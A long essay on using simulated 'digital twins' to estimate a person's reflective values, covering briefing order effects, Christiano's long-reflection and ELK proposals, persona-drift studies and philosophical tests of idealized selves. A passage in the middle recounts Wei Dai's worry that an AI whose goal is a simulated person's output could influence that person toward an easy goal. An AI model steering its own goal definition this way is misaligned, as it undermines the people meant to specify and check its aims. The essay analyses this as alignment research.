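Two people can give Ana the same facts and leave her with different opinions. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes a procedure that the philosopher Richard Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person draws on logic, the science of their day and other facts for which there is public evidence, and pictures, "repeatedly and vividly", each fact that could affect their desires. Brandt defined what is good as what a person would desire afterwards.

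That rule leaves a lot for someone to decide. A vivid account of a fund that pays for a village clinic three centuries from now could describe either a child waiting there for medicine or a child who goes without medicine today because the money is in the fund. Repeating one account ten times and the other twice would presumably influence many readers.

Research on people gives some support to this worry. *Beyond the Obvious*, a study of how people process vivid information, cites earlier findings that such information disproportionately influences judgments and decisions. Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) compared ways of warning consumers about misleading advertisements and recalled products. Pictures, and text that evoked images, changed people's implicit attitudes (roughly, their automatic reactions) more than plain text did, even when the effects on stated attitudes were similar. Two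 briefings might therefore lead Ana to the same stated answer but incline her toward different answers to the next question. These studies concern people, mostly as consumers, so they don't show how strongly a digital twin would respond, but they give a builder reason to test it.

Which facts to include is just as open a question. Brandt includes every fact that could change the person's desires, but the builder can't know which facts those are without testing their effects. Brandt also limits the facts to the science of the day. Loeb, in a passage gwern quotes, objects that this limit would make a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. For example, a smoker in 1900 who knew all the science of the time might have found little reason to stop. Without the limit, nobody could write the complete briefing, because some of the relevant facts are still unknown.

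According to Gwern's summary, Loeb worried that a person's judgments of what is good may keep changing as the person learns more. If so, the answer depends on when the builder stops adding information. It can also depend on the order in which the person learns the facts, which Railton had to assume made no difference in the end.

Here is a simple invented case. Ana's twin starts at 80 and reads two accurate reports. One describes an endowment that has lasted for centuries and, taken alone, supports an answer of 40. The other describes funds that governments seized, and supports 80. Suppose that each report moves the twin halfway from its current answer to the one the report supports:

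- If the endowment comes first, the answer goes from 80 to 60 and then to 70.
- If the seizures come first, the answer stays at 80 and then falls to 60.

The later report counts for more. Reversing the order changes the result by the square of the fraction moved times the distance between the answers the reports support, which here is 0.5² × 40 = 10 units. Whoever chooses the order can therefore shift the result by 10 units without writing anything false. A reader who collected both reports before weighing them equally would reach the same answer in either order.

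### What to vary when briefing a twin

Sobel's ice cream test, which varies the order of the flavours, is a good model for briefing a twin. The builder can't ask Ana for the right informed answer, but can still find out which choices in preparing the briefing affect the result.

The builder can test how much the answer depends on each fact by leaving out one at a time. If a single case of a seized fund accounts for most of the change, the conclusion depends on whether that case is typical. This test can't identify facts that everyone forgot to include. To look for those, the builder could ask people who disagree about the fund to assemble separate collections of facts, then test the twin on each collection and on all of them together. The collections should cover both of Ana's reasons, since a briefing that discusses only the reliability of funds omits any facts that might bear on what she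 owes to people whose needs she can see. Adding facts until the answer stops changing gives some protection against the builder stopping when the answer suits them.

Ten documents can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so the builder can test only a sample. Ten orders are enough for each document to appear once in every position. Each order needs a fresh copy of the twin so that earlier briefings don't affect the result. When the documents contain only evidence about funds, the order shouldn't matter, and if the answers range from 60 to 70, the builder should report that range. But changing the order of experiences can change what the person is evaluating. A first kiss, to use Sobel's example, is the experience it is partly because no other kiss came before it.

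To test whether the wording of a briefing affects the twin's answer, the builder could ask an advocate for future generations, an advocate for the living and someone with no stake in the question to each write up the same list of facts. The writers shouldn't see the twin's answers until they have finished, and another person should check that none of them has added or dropped anything. The builder can also turn a story into plain prose, or state the survival rate of funds as a failure rate. If the twin answers 52 after one version and 68 after another, its answers depend on the wording as well as the facts. Averaging them wouldn't recover Ana's own view, since the average depends on which versions the builder included. Giving one copy all the versions might help, because it could notice that they describe the same facts.

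The builder could teach Ana's twin about the future by letting her read about it or by having her live there for a simulated year. Ana thinks people owe more to those whose needs they can see. After that year the twin would have seen the needs of future people, so her answer might fall from 60 to 45 even though she still held the same principle.

Whether this counts as better information depends on why she holds her view. She may trust what she can see because it is a reliable guide to what people need, in which case an accurate simulation could be one too. Or she may think she has special duties to people alive at the same time as her, and a simulated visit wouldn't change who those people are. The builder can ask the real Ana which it is before running anything.

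The builder should also give another copy an equally long experience among people in need today. If that copy gives the living 75 units, the answers may depend mainly on which people Ana has just spent time with. The builder should then report the 60 from the written briefing as a separate result and list the other two answers beside it.

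## Adding time and reasoning ability

A briefing gives Ana facts, but she still has to work out what follows from them, which might take months. She would have to ask herself why it matters to her whether she can see a need, and notice where two of her opinions conflict. A simulation can give her those months, and it can also make her quicker or more careful. Adding time carries some risk, even though it brings in nobody else's facts or tastes, because the longer a copy runs, the more chances a small error in it has to affect the answer.

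### One brain and a very long time

The most ambitious version of this idea is still Christiano's 2012 proposal, in which a mathematical model of one person's brain reflects for centuries, with enormously powerful simulated computers to help, and its output becomes the AI's goal. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI only has to estimate the result. Christiano chose this setup because he thought people who fear a catastrophe should work on avoiding it and can leave the philosophy to someone with more time, even if that person is hypothetical. He also thought a precise proposal would attract precise objections.

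In this proposal, the builder supplies only time and tools. If the simulated person wants to become more intelligent, they can work out how to do so safely, or build an AI inside the simulation to help. The person therefore chooses their own improvements, which seems more faithful than having the builder choose them.

The builder still has to make many other choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model of the brain should include hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave it out. But people may care about suffering partly because they can suffer themselves, so someone who had never been hungry might reach colder conclusions. The essay's author thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, and suspects that other people's reasoning also depends on their bodies. The builder must also decide how long to run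 the simulation. The person's views might eventually settle, but that could depend on the simulated setting, such as whether it includes occasional crises.

Alex Flint, who has written critically about extrapolated volition, describes how a setting could mislead the person inside it. He imagines a world whose AI researchers consider astrology common sense. When their model of the world doesn't show the planets governing people's lives, they adjust it until it does. A person who reflects for a long time inside that model will find plenty of evidence for astrology. Ana's builder could make the same mistake with public funds. If the builder assumes that institutions last and simulates a history in which they do, centuries of careful study will convince Ana that her doubts were wrong.

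Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, raised two other objections. He pointed out that an AI might gain a lot of power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition of its goal. He also worried that the AI could influence the simulated person. The AI's goal is whatever that person outputs, so it would benefit if they chose something easy to achieve. It can't send them a message, but if they try to predict how it will behave, its behaviour can affect their decision. Another commenter replied that the simulation should take no input from the AI and should never run a copy of it. That would prevent the most obvious kind of influence, although people with centuries to think might decide to model the AI anyway.

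### Handing over to a slightly later self

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is about how to get an AI to state honestly what it knows. It describes a different version, in which judgment is handed on from day to day instead of one person reflecting for centuries. Today's person judges only what might happen to them over the next 24 hours, such as whether they are safe, and says whom they would trust to judge after that. Usually this will be themselves a day later, but they can pick someone else if they are about to die or know someone wiser. The next person does the same. After many handovers, someone may understand enough to judge the distant future, which today's person can't.

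When Wei Dai asked what was wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano agreed that an AI might be unable to reason about the old definition. He also had what he called a more minor concern, that the definition relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones. They might reach bad conclusions, or at least different conclusions from ours. Later in the exchange he sounded more worried, saying that very alien humans scared him because they might behave strangely and would be hard for an AI to reason about. Ideally, he wanted everyone in the chain to be indistinguishable from a real person living in the real world.

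Wei Dai doubted that the new version would achieve this. A chain of trusted successors might lead to someone in an unlikely and unfamiliar future, whom the AI couldn't predict well. That person would also be busy with their own life and have no reason to think about what today's person should do. One could copy them into a virtual environment and explain the problem, but the copy would know it wasn't in the real world, a situation the new version was supposed to avoid.

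Christiano replied that each person would judge only their own future, so nobody would need to evaluate a strange world. But he admitted that this might not fully work, because a wiser successor who realized that something in their past had gone wrong might keep quiet about it. They might fear that reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different past in which they never existed. He wrote that it wasn't clear how to handle this.

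The AI in the 2021 version also doesn't have to predict the final verdict in any detail. According to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, it mainly has to keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they have decided what they want. In the discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a member of the project likewise says that the work is no substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect. This removes much of the need for a simulation, but it doesn't help someone who needs Ana's considered answer this year.

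The report's discussion of manipulation is more useful to Ana's builder. It describes a person who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant paperclip marketer. Five years later, the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in their reflection looks wrong to them. But beforehand they would have been just as happy to see any of thousands of other advertisements, and almost all the versions of them who saw those think that devoting their life to paperclips is a mistake. Comparing the versions makes the odd conclusion stand out, even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked. Similarly, a builder could run many copies of Ana in settings that she considers equally good, and distrust a conclusion that only one copy reaches.

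The report gives its own counterexample, in which people stay sane only while breathing air much like ours and slowly go mad in most other atmospheres. Most simulated copies would then be mad, and the sane ones would look like the exceptions. The report suggests keeping people in conditions similar to those they are adapted to and changing these slowly. By that standard, it is risky to start by giving a person centuries alone with a supercomputer.

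### How small departures accumulate

Before the 2021 report, Christiano had sketched a way to measure how much of what a person values is lost over a chain of handovers. At each step, the person looks at who they have become and estimates the fraction lost in the replacement. Multiplying the fractions that survive each step gives the total that remains. With hourly steps, a loss of one part in a million per step leaves about 99% after a year, while one part in a thousand leaves about 0.02%.

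The same arithmetic applies to a single verdict. Suppose Ana would still give more than half of the fund to the living after proper reflection, and that each stage of a simulation has a 2% chance of replacing this verdict with another for no good reason. If the stages are independent and nothing restores a lost verdict, the probability that hers survives 50 stages is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

An observer comparing any two neighbouring stages would find the process 98% reliable. Each stage would have to be about 99.9% reliable to raise the overall probability above 0.95.

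The calculation counts only changes that happen for no good reason. If an argument that Ana would accept changes her mind, the simulation is doing what it is for. It also assumes that mistakes are permanent, and people often notice their mistakes. Suppose that a lost verdict has an 18% chance of being restored at each later stage, perhaps because Ana rereads her notes and finds the error. The probability that her verdict is in place then falls towards a floor:

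0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.90

After 50 stages it is still about 0.90. Correction doesn't have to be very reliable to make a large difference, but it must refer to something that hasn't changed along with Ana, such as her original interview, the evidence itself or the real Ana. A later version of her who has forgotten why she cared about visible need may reread the notes and approve of the error.

The stages may also fail to be independent. If all the risk comes from one flaw in the copy, present from the start or not at all, a verdict that survives the first stage may survive all the others, and 50 stages are no worse than one. A constant bias is more dangerous. Suppose Ana's answer moves by one unit at each handover, and each version of her approves the next because one unit seems close enough. If the moves are random, her answer will typically end about six units from where it started after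 35 handovers. If they all go in the same direction, it will go from 80 to 45.

### Drift in long conversations

Digital twins have a similar problem that researchers call persona drift, the tendency of a language model to move away from its assigned character as a conversation gets longer. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, studied it in 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD, telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half by the student. After every four turns, four language models that hadn't seen the student's description rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3.

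The researchers left some conversations alone and tried to correct the drift in others. They compared three kinds of correction:

- A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced the rate of drift by 22–27%.
- Repeating the student's full description reduced it by 35–38%.
- Instructions from another model, which compared the student's recent behaviour with their behaviour at the start and said what to change, reduced it by 87%.

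None of these eliminated drift. Leins and colleagues also found no evidence that correcting the model when it had drifted worked better than correcting it on a fixed schedule. They cite a 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues that instead used retraining, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. All of these conversations are very short compared with a year of reflection. The ratings also came from language models and covered symptoms rather than values, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how quickly Ana's principles would fade.

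*SPASM* (2026) describes a test that a builder could adapt for values. Before each turn, the researchers make a separate copy of the conversation and ask the model a fixed set of questions about its character. They then measure how far its answers have moved from those it gave at the start. Because the questions never enter the real conversation, they can't influence it. Ana's builder could ask her twin at every stage what people owe to those whose needs they can see. But earlier experiments that Leins and colleagues cite found that models can keep describing their character correctly when asked directly, while their spontaneous behaviour drifts. A twin might therefore still state Ana's principle after it had stopped applying it.

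*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) finds that replies increasingly drift back to what the underlying model would say by default, because recent text comes to outweigh the character's description. The system it studies compresses a character into a short list of numbers, so the result may not hold for ordinary prompts. If Ana's and Ben's twins drift this way, both will resemble the generic model more the longer they think, and they will appear to converge through reflection.

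A model can also drift away from its usual behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far models' internal activity moves from their default role of helpful assistant, using 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. The models stayed close to that role when discussing code or writing. They moved far from it when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or asked about the nature and self-awareness of AI. Reflecting on what one owes to others is probably more like these conversations than like coding, although the experiment didn't test twins of real people.

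A builder might want Ana's twin to argue with an opponent, since good arguments are part of good reflection, but debate could also make the twin less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which instructions to debate made characters less stable when several models talked to each other. It also cites an older experiment in which a 2023 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

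Correcting the drift can also undo the reflection. The most effective method in the ADHD study pulls the character back towards its behaviour at the start, which is right for a student whose symptoms shouldn't change in half an hour. Applied to everything about Ana, it would also pull her answer back to 80. The builder therefore has to decide which of her traits may change. Her memories and her way of talking can probably stay fixed. Her view of what she owes to people she can see is harder to classify, because a change in it could be a proper result of reflection or just drift.

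### How the person learns

A brain emulation that ran for a simulated year would change too. If it accurately copied both the current state of Ana's brain and how it learns, most of those changes would be ones Ana could have gone through herself. The emulation might become bored, lonely or stubborn, which could harm its judgment, but these changes would still come from how Ana's brain works. A digital twin built from a record of what Ana said doesn't copy how her brain learns.

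In his Twitter imitator thought experiment, Flint imagines a table that lists, for every English word, how likely each other word is to follow it in his tweets. The table can produce short phrases that sound a little like him. He thinks no method of extrapolation, however advanced, could turn it into a wiser version of him, because it doesn't contain whatever in him could become wiser. He then imagines training a 2022 language model on all of Elon Musk's tweets. Both the data and the model are much richer, but nobody has a theory of what a model must capture about a person before it can grow wiser as that person would.

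He adds a useful test, which is to imagine a method that produces deep wisdom from a single pixel of a photograph of your face, or from one answer to a yes-or-no question. Even if the wisdom were real, it would have come from the method rather than from you. The builder of Ana's twin can run a similar test by giving the twin less and less of her interview. If a few lines about her lead to the same profound essay as the whole transcript, the rest of what she said contributed little to it.

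Ana's interview probably contains a lot about her opinions and little about how she changes them. It may not show whether she is persuaded by a good argument at once, resists it for a month, or accepts it and goes on acting as before. Research on simulated school students gives some idea of how well models can imitate the way people learn and change. Leins and colleagues cite research in which models performed well on tasks even when told to play struggling students. They also cite a study of real tutoring conversations in which prompting alone produced poor imitations of learners, and fine-tuning did better but still had limits. Another team got large improvements by building its simulated students from records of what real students had learned before. So the builder should ask Ana about times she changed her mind, and look for letters or messages from those times, since people may not remember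 accurately what persuaded them.

Asking for more ability creates another problem. A model trained to predict text treats everything in the prompt as evidence about who is writing. Suppose it is 99% sure that the writer is Ana, and the text now calls for a brilliant philosophical argument. Ana would produce one with probability 0.001, and the other possible writers with probability 0.5. The probability that the writer is Ana becomes:

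(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

With added time and reasoning ability, the best prediction of what a person would conclude becomes mostly a prediction of somebody else. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a version of this problem for models that only predict text, in which a model asked for work beyond any human's ability predicts what an AI would write. Today's chatbots have had much further training beyond text prediction, and a person's digital twin asked to be brilliant may answer with the underlying model's own abilities, as current twins already do on quizzes.

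A builder can reduce this risk by giving the twin outside help instead of making it more intelligent. A separate model could look for contradictions in what the twin has said, or work out what a premise implies, and put the result in terms Ana would understand. The twin then only has to predict whether she would accept each step. This is much closer to answering her interview questions than writing a treatise would be, and the real Ana can read the same steps and say where she disagrees. The help isn't neutral, because the separate model chooses which contradictions to mention. But those choices are visible, whereas a more intelligent twin may give a conclusion without showing how it got there.

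### Correcting errors in reasoning

Removing a person's mistakes may not reveal a complete set of preferences. Some improvements do seem to add nothing to the person. If Ana makes a mistake in arithmetic, correcting it appears only to uncover what she meant all along. Economists often treat people's choices in this way, as if lapses of attention or reasoning hid sensible preferences. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that there is no general reason to believe that such an "inner rational agent" exists.

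Suppose Ana chooses a clinic over a library, a library over a seed bank, and a seed bank over a clinic. These choices form a circle, so she must change at least one to have a consistent ranking. Reversing her choice between the seed bank and the clinic puts the clinic at the top, while reversing one of the others puts the library or the seed bank there. Each repair changes only one choice, and we can't tell from the three choices alone which one is the mistake. A simulation that makes Ana consistent has to pick a repair, and it may pick the one that fits the underlying model's preferences.

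Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, presents the objection as a dilemma. If informed preferences are real attitudes that people hold, psychology gives no reason to think people have them. If they are only what a person would prefer in hypothetical circumstances, they may have too little to do with that person's welfare. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that a version of himself with radically different mental capacities would be a different individual, and so couldn't judge his welfare.

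Fumagalli has two replies. The first is that nobody needs to find an inner agent, because a theory can say what conditions preferences must meet, such as resting on accurate information and not going in circles, without claiming that the person's mind already contains such preferences. The second is that preferences meeting these conditions are connected to welfare, because people whose preferences meet them tend to do better by their own goals. For example, someone with Ana's circular preferences might pay one unit to swap the clinic for the seed bank, another to swap the seed bank for the library, and a third to get the clinic back, which would leave her where she started but three units poorer.

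This is a good reason for Ana to want consistent preferences, but it doesn't favor any of the three repairs, since each would stop her from losing money. For such cases, Fumagalli draws on a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose that Ana, offered all three projects at once, picks the clinic. The method then ranks the clinic above the library, because she never picks the library when she could have the clinic. It also ranks the library above the seed bank. It doesn't rank the clinic against the seed bank, because she has chosen each of them when the other was available.

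The method has an exception for demonstrable mistakes. If Ana picked the seed bank only because she misread its description, the builder can discard that choice. Otherwise the question stays open. Bernheim concedes that the method may settle little when someone's choices are inconsistent throughout. Fumagalli thinks such thorough inconsistency is rare, and points to experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed them. A simulation can therefore find Ana's circular choices and show them to her, which is more modest than repairing her preferences.

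Fumagalli's defence also does not support replacing Ana's reasoning with a far more powerful kind and reporting the resulting ranking as hers. It covers preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, and allows for some remaining ignorance and inconsistency. He rejects the stronger theory, based on what people would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, as extreme and untenable. A builder who relies on him can still correct Ana's arithmetic and her misreadings, and can leave the clinic and the seed bank unranked.

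## Deciding when the improved simulation no longer speaks for the person

If a simulation corrects Ana's arithmetic, the answer is still hers, but if it replaces her mind with a vastly more capable one, the answer probably isn't, even if the builder started from her interview. Somewhere between these cases, the improved Ana stops speaking for the actual one, though she may still give good advice, as a wise stranger might.

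Philosophers and writers on AI have suggested many ways to tell whether an improved self still represents the original, but a few short cases raise problems for all of them.

### Four changed minds

In one of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Suppose a machine can inspect Fred's mind, and finds that this is a rationalization and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to grow into a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The machine predicts that this hope will get stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that there are no such beings, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated volition doesn't include killing Steve. (He would refuse to help with a murder anyway.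 He is only asking whether it would count as helping Fred.)

The other cases come from Carlsmith's essay on idealized values:

- A certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too.
- People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to see this as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. The signals are the same kind that travel, good food and love produce. Someone who now cares more about other things learns that the machine would change their mind.
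- "Galaxy Joe" is a version of Carlsmith himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. His ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that compute something for which the actual Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The actual Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe calls a mistake of "truly ridiculous severity".

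Most readers will probably accept that the less hateful Fred speaks for Fred but be less sure about the others. A good test should either explain this difference or give a reason to ignore it.

### Continuity and agreement

One test is psychological continuity. An improved self passes if it developed from the actual person in steps that each kept most of the person's memories, traits and aims. Real people persist this way, and we let a woman of 70 speak for herself although she has changed a great deal since she was 20. Carlsmith points out that subjectivists needn't settle whether galaxy Joe, his imagined improved self, is literally the same person as Joe, because continuity may be enough.

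But continuity is too easy to achieve. The altruist who becomes an egoist keeps all his memories and most of his habits. Many small steps can also lead almost anywhere, just as a copy of Ana could drift from 80 to 45 one unit at a time. Carlsmith asks if someone deciding whether to have their dog Fido put down should consult a version of Fido enhanced until it has a godlike mind. Few people would treat its verdict as Fido's own. Carlsmith also asks what, if anything, makes humans different.

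Another test is whether the person would agree with the improved self's conclusion once someone had explained it. Yudkowsky recommends this standard for everyday life, because people are bad at predicting each other's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. A friend helping Fred shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. The builder can run this test by explaining the simulated Ana's conclusion to the real Ana and asking whether she agrees.

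But this test gives odd results for Fred and the altruist. Fred would probably deny that he hates Steve, so a short explanation wouldn't persuade him, and the test might rule out the one improved self that most people accept. The altruist would reject a summary of the novel's case for egoism but would agree after reading the book, so the altruist's result depends on whether reading the book counts as hearing an explanation.

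A comment on *CEV*, a forum post about extrapolated volition, discusses people who won't listen, such as a fundamentalist Christian who might only start shouting if told that God doesn't exist. The commenter would instead model the Christian as already sharing the AI's expectations about what will happen. This avoids the shouting match, but the simulation can no longer test whether the Christian would come to accept those expectations, because it was given them from the start.

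### Approval before and after

The builder could ask whether the person, as they are now, approves of the procedure that will change them. This fits the idea that a person's values should come from the person. Yudkowsky relies on this kind of approval in his definition of extrapolated volition, which includes what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were". Fred wishes to be free of hatred, so the less hateful Fred passes this test, while the altruist's converted self fails it because the altruist doesn't want to become an egoist.

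Carlsmith points out that people can be torn about what kind of person to become, and telling them to use the best procedure for deciding is like telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to vote by the best one. He also finds it unclear why a wish about one's wishes should override the wish itself when both belong to the same person, as when Fred wants Steve dead and also wants not to hate. And if present approval decides which procedure is right, nobody can be mistaken about the procedure. Yet some people would approve of one that locks in their false beliefs, or agree to stare at a pattern of pixels that will brainwash them.

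The post *CEV* suggests that the self someone wishes to be depends mostly on grand ideals, which everyday life has done little to moderate. A Marxist and a libertarian, for example, may treat their neighbours in much the same way but have completely different ideal worlds. The post adds that a person's imagined paradise could turn out to be hell, quite possibly even for them. Approving of a better self in the abstract is therefore weak evidence that the person would like the result.

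The opposite approach is to ask the improved self, who knows what both outlooks are like. Another comment on the same post applies this to a heroin addict. If the addict, without the craving but otherwise hardly changed, would be glad to have lost it, that is evidence the craving shouldn't count.

This seems right for heroin, but all four improved selves in the cases above would approve of how they changed. As Carlsmith says, anyone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Changing only one desire at a time doesn't solve the problem. If Ana lost her special concern for people whose needs she can see, she might come to regard it as favouritism and be glad it was gone. She might be just as glad if the builder had strengthened that concern instead.

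Using both approvals would at least exclude the egoist. But someone still has to decide how much each should count, and Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop checking that decision. Suppose your values are whatever ten copies of you would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He would ask why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or have someone check the checkers.

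### Full information

This would be easier if some procedure had authority regardless of what the person thought of it. The procedure Carlsmith finds most compelling is giving the person full information, or putting them in a position to really understand. If there are no values out in the world to discover, someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world, and so has no reason to put off a decision.

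Information clearly helps in Carlsmith's example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but would stop worrying about its happiness if he knew it was a simple robot without consciousness. But Carlsmith gives eight examples of values that someone might revise, and Alfred's is the only one that fits this pattern neatly. In another, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that the same money would probably save several lives. He would donate it if he pictured those lives vividly. The vividness would change his mind, since he already knows the relevant fact.

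A builder who adds vividness, empathy or calm needs a reason to prefer them to their opposites. Carlsmith asks why the person should judge in "a cool hour, instead of a hot one". The facts don't answer this, so the builder's own values can influence the choice without anyone noticing. Standards borrowed from fields such as physics, where we can check our answers, may not help. Carlsmith argues that if scientists prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple, that doesn't explain why anyone should prefer simple values when there is no truth about values to find. Enoch's comparison with a watch raises the same difficulty.

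The test also gives the strongest support in the cases people doubt most. Full information presumably includes what is in the novel and what the machine feels like, and galaxy Joe has full information by definition. The test gives less support in Fred's case, because he could learn that he hates Steve and go on hating him, so the reduction in hatred matters most there.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If Clippy's programmers wrote this goal into a particular slot in its code, they could make Clippy much more intelligent and then check the slot to see whether the goal had changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits. If they had one, we could read their goals from it and would have little need for an idealized self.

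### Reasons and manipulation

The builder could judge a change by how it came about, and count it if it came through reasons and the same method would not have worked for every conclusion. If an orator could convince Ana of anything, his convincing her to give the living 45 units is no evidence for 45. The builder can check for this by having the same simulated orator argue for 95. If Ana's twin accepts that too, the orator's skill probably explains the first change.

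Applied strictly, this test would disqualify some of what people care about most. Carlsmith notes that people become attached to the home town and family they happen to have, and would have become attached to different ones had they grown up with them. He also thinks the test is too narrow, and worries that some ideas could take over a mind because of their content. The novel passes the test, because its effect depends on what it says, and a blank book or a cookbook would not make anyone an egoist.

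The experience machine probably fails. Strong enough bliss could presumably make people value whatever came with it, but love and good food may do the same. Fred's case doesn't fit well either, because reducing his hatred isn't an argument, and a similar treatment could reduce his love for his sister. The change seems legitimate because Fred already believes hatred is no reason to kill, which gives him his own reason to accept it.

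### Whether the advice would move the person

In 1996, Rosati proposed a test that gives both the actual and the improved person a say. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains it using two sets of conditions. Ordinary good conditions are those in which most people make most of their judgments. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of strong emotion. Ideal conditions add whatever knowledge and rationality would make a person's judgment of their own good fully reliable. For an option to be good for someone, two things must be true:

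- Under ideal conditions, the person would want their actual self to choose the option, when considering the actual self's situation as someone about to enter it.
- Under ordinary good conditions, the actual person cares about what they would want under ideal conditions.

Ana therefore doesn't have to see for herself why 45 is the right answer, as long as on an ordinary day she cares what an ideal Ana would want her to do. Learning that the ideal Ana wants 45 would then give her some motivation to choose it. The improved self can use reasoning that the actual person can't follow, but only if the actual person cares what it concludes.

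Rosati was writing about what is good for a person, so applying her test to a murder or a public fund takes it beyond its original purpose. If we apply it anyway, the less hateful Fred probably passes, because a calm Fred hopes to become like him. The altruist probably wouldn't care what his egoist self wanted. Galaxy Joe is a harder case. Carlsmith is tempted to ask how he would feel about the mirrors if he really understood them, which suggests that he cares about the answer. But he hesitates once he sees what galaxy Joe wants, so his response may depend on whether he hears about the ideal conditions or the result.

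Hawkins argues that what is best for someone may require a change they don't want to make. One example is Martha, an artist whose recurring depression improves her art. A drug would end the depression, but it would also change her personality slightly and make her art worse. It would let her have healthy relationships and succeed at other things, and Hawkins supposes that this would be the best life for her. Even on a good day, knowing all this might not motivate Martha to take the drug, especially if she couldn't identify with the person she would become. Another example is Maud, a religious ascetic who avoids pleasure because she believes it comes from the devil. If pleasure is what makes a life good, Maud's best choice is to start changing her beliefs, but she has no desire to.

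Hawkins directs these examples at the simpler view that facts about a person's possible good must motivate that person. The examples could also count against Rosati's version, if Maud doesn't care what she would want under ideal conditions. Hawkins adds that it is extremely hard to know whether anyone passes Rosati's test. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues that the test is inconsistent with every substantive theory of well-being.

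These objections apply to the test as a condition on what is good for someone, and they are weaker against it as a test of representation. The drug may be best for Martha, and a simulation that recommends it may be giving excellent advice. But if she hears the recommendation on a good day and doesn't care about it at all, it is hard to say that the simulation speaks for her. A more basic difficulty is that the test assumes someone could judge under ideal conditions. Rosati herself had argued a year earlier that no single standpoint could take in all the people one might become.

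### Where the tests disagree

The table gives a plausible verdict on whether each improved self still speaks for the original person. Some verdicts depend on details that the cases don't specify.

| Test | Less hateful Fred | Converted egoist | Machine user | Galaxy Joe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Agreement once explained | Only after long argument | Only if he reads the novel | Probably not | No |
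| Approval beforehand | Yes | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Approval afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full information | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change through reasons | Partly | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Advice moves the person | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

Approval beforehand and Rosati's test come closest to what most people would say, probably because both rely on the judgment of the person as they are. For the same reason, both can go wrong when the person is mistaken. If Maud is wrong about the devil, her refusal to become someone who enjoys life rests on that error.

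Combining the tests doesn't help much. A builder who accepts any self that passes at least one test will accept all four, since each approves of itself. Requiring a clear pass on every test would exclude even the less hateful Fred.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith generalizes from these failures and raises three objections to the view that an improved version of you determines what is valuable for you.

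The first problem is circularity. Someone has to choose the procedure that produces the improved self, and if the improved self chooses it, almost any procedure can produce a self that approves of it. The second is indeterminacy. You might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, move to Delaware with her, and end up reading Seneca. Had you met someone else first, you might have developed different values. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that a more careful process of reflection would avoid this. What someone would choose on reflection could even depend on the weather or their breakfast.

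He takes seriously the reply that these paths might converge, or that some vagueness is harmless. No remotely plausible ideal version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. But he doesn't think convergence would settle the matter.

Carlsmith's third charge is passivity. Suppose you should do whatever you would do if you knew everything, and you now know everything. Then you should do whatever a person in your position would do, but you are that person, and you are still waiting to find out. He thinks people who always try to match some better self never learn to decide for themselves. At some point they have to make a choice that creates their values, because there is nothing left to discover.

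Carlsmith therefore treats hypothetical selves as possible advisors. A friend was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self and the parts of him that would lead to it. Carlsmith often imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can visit any time or place and has unlimited patience, but is not much smarter than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. If the ghost could modify itself and found a civilization, he would defer to it at first. He would become less confident as its values grew harder to understand, and he would have to decide when to stop listening.

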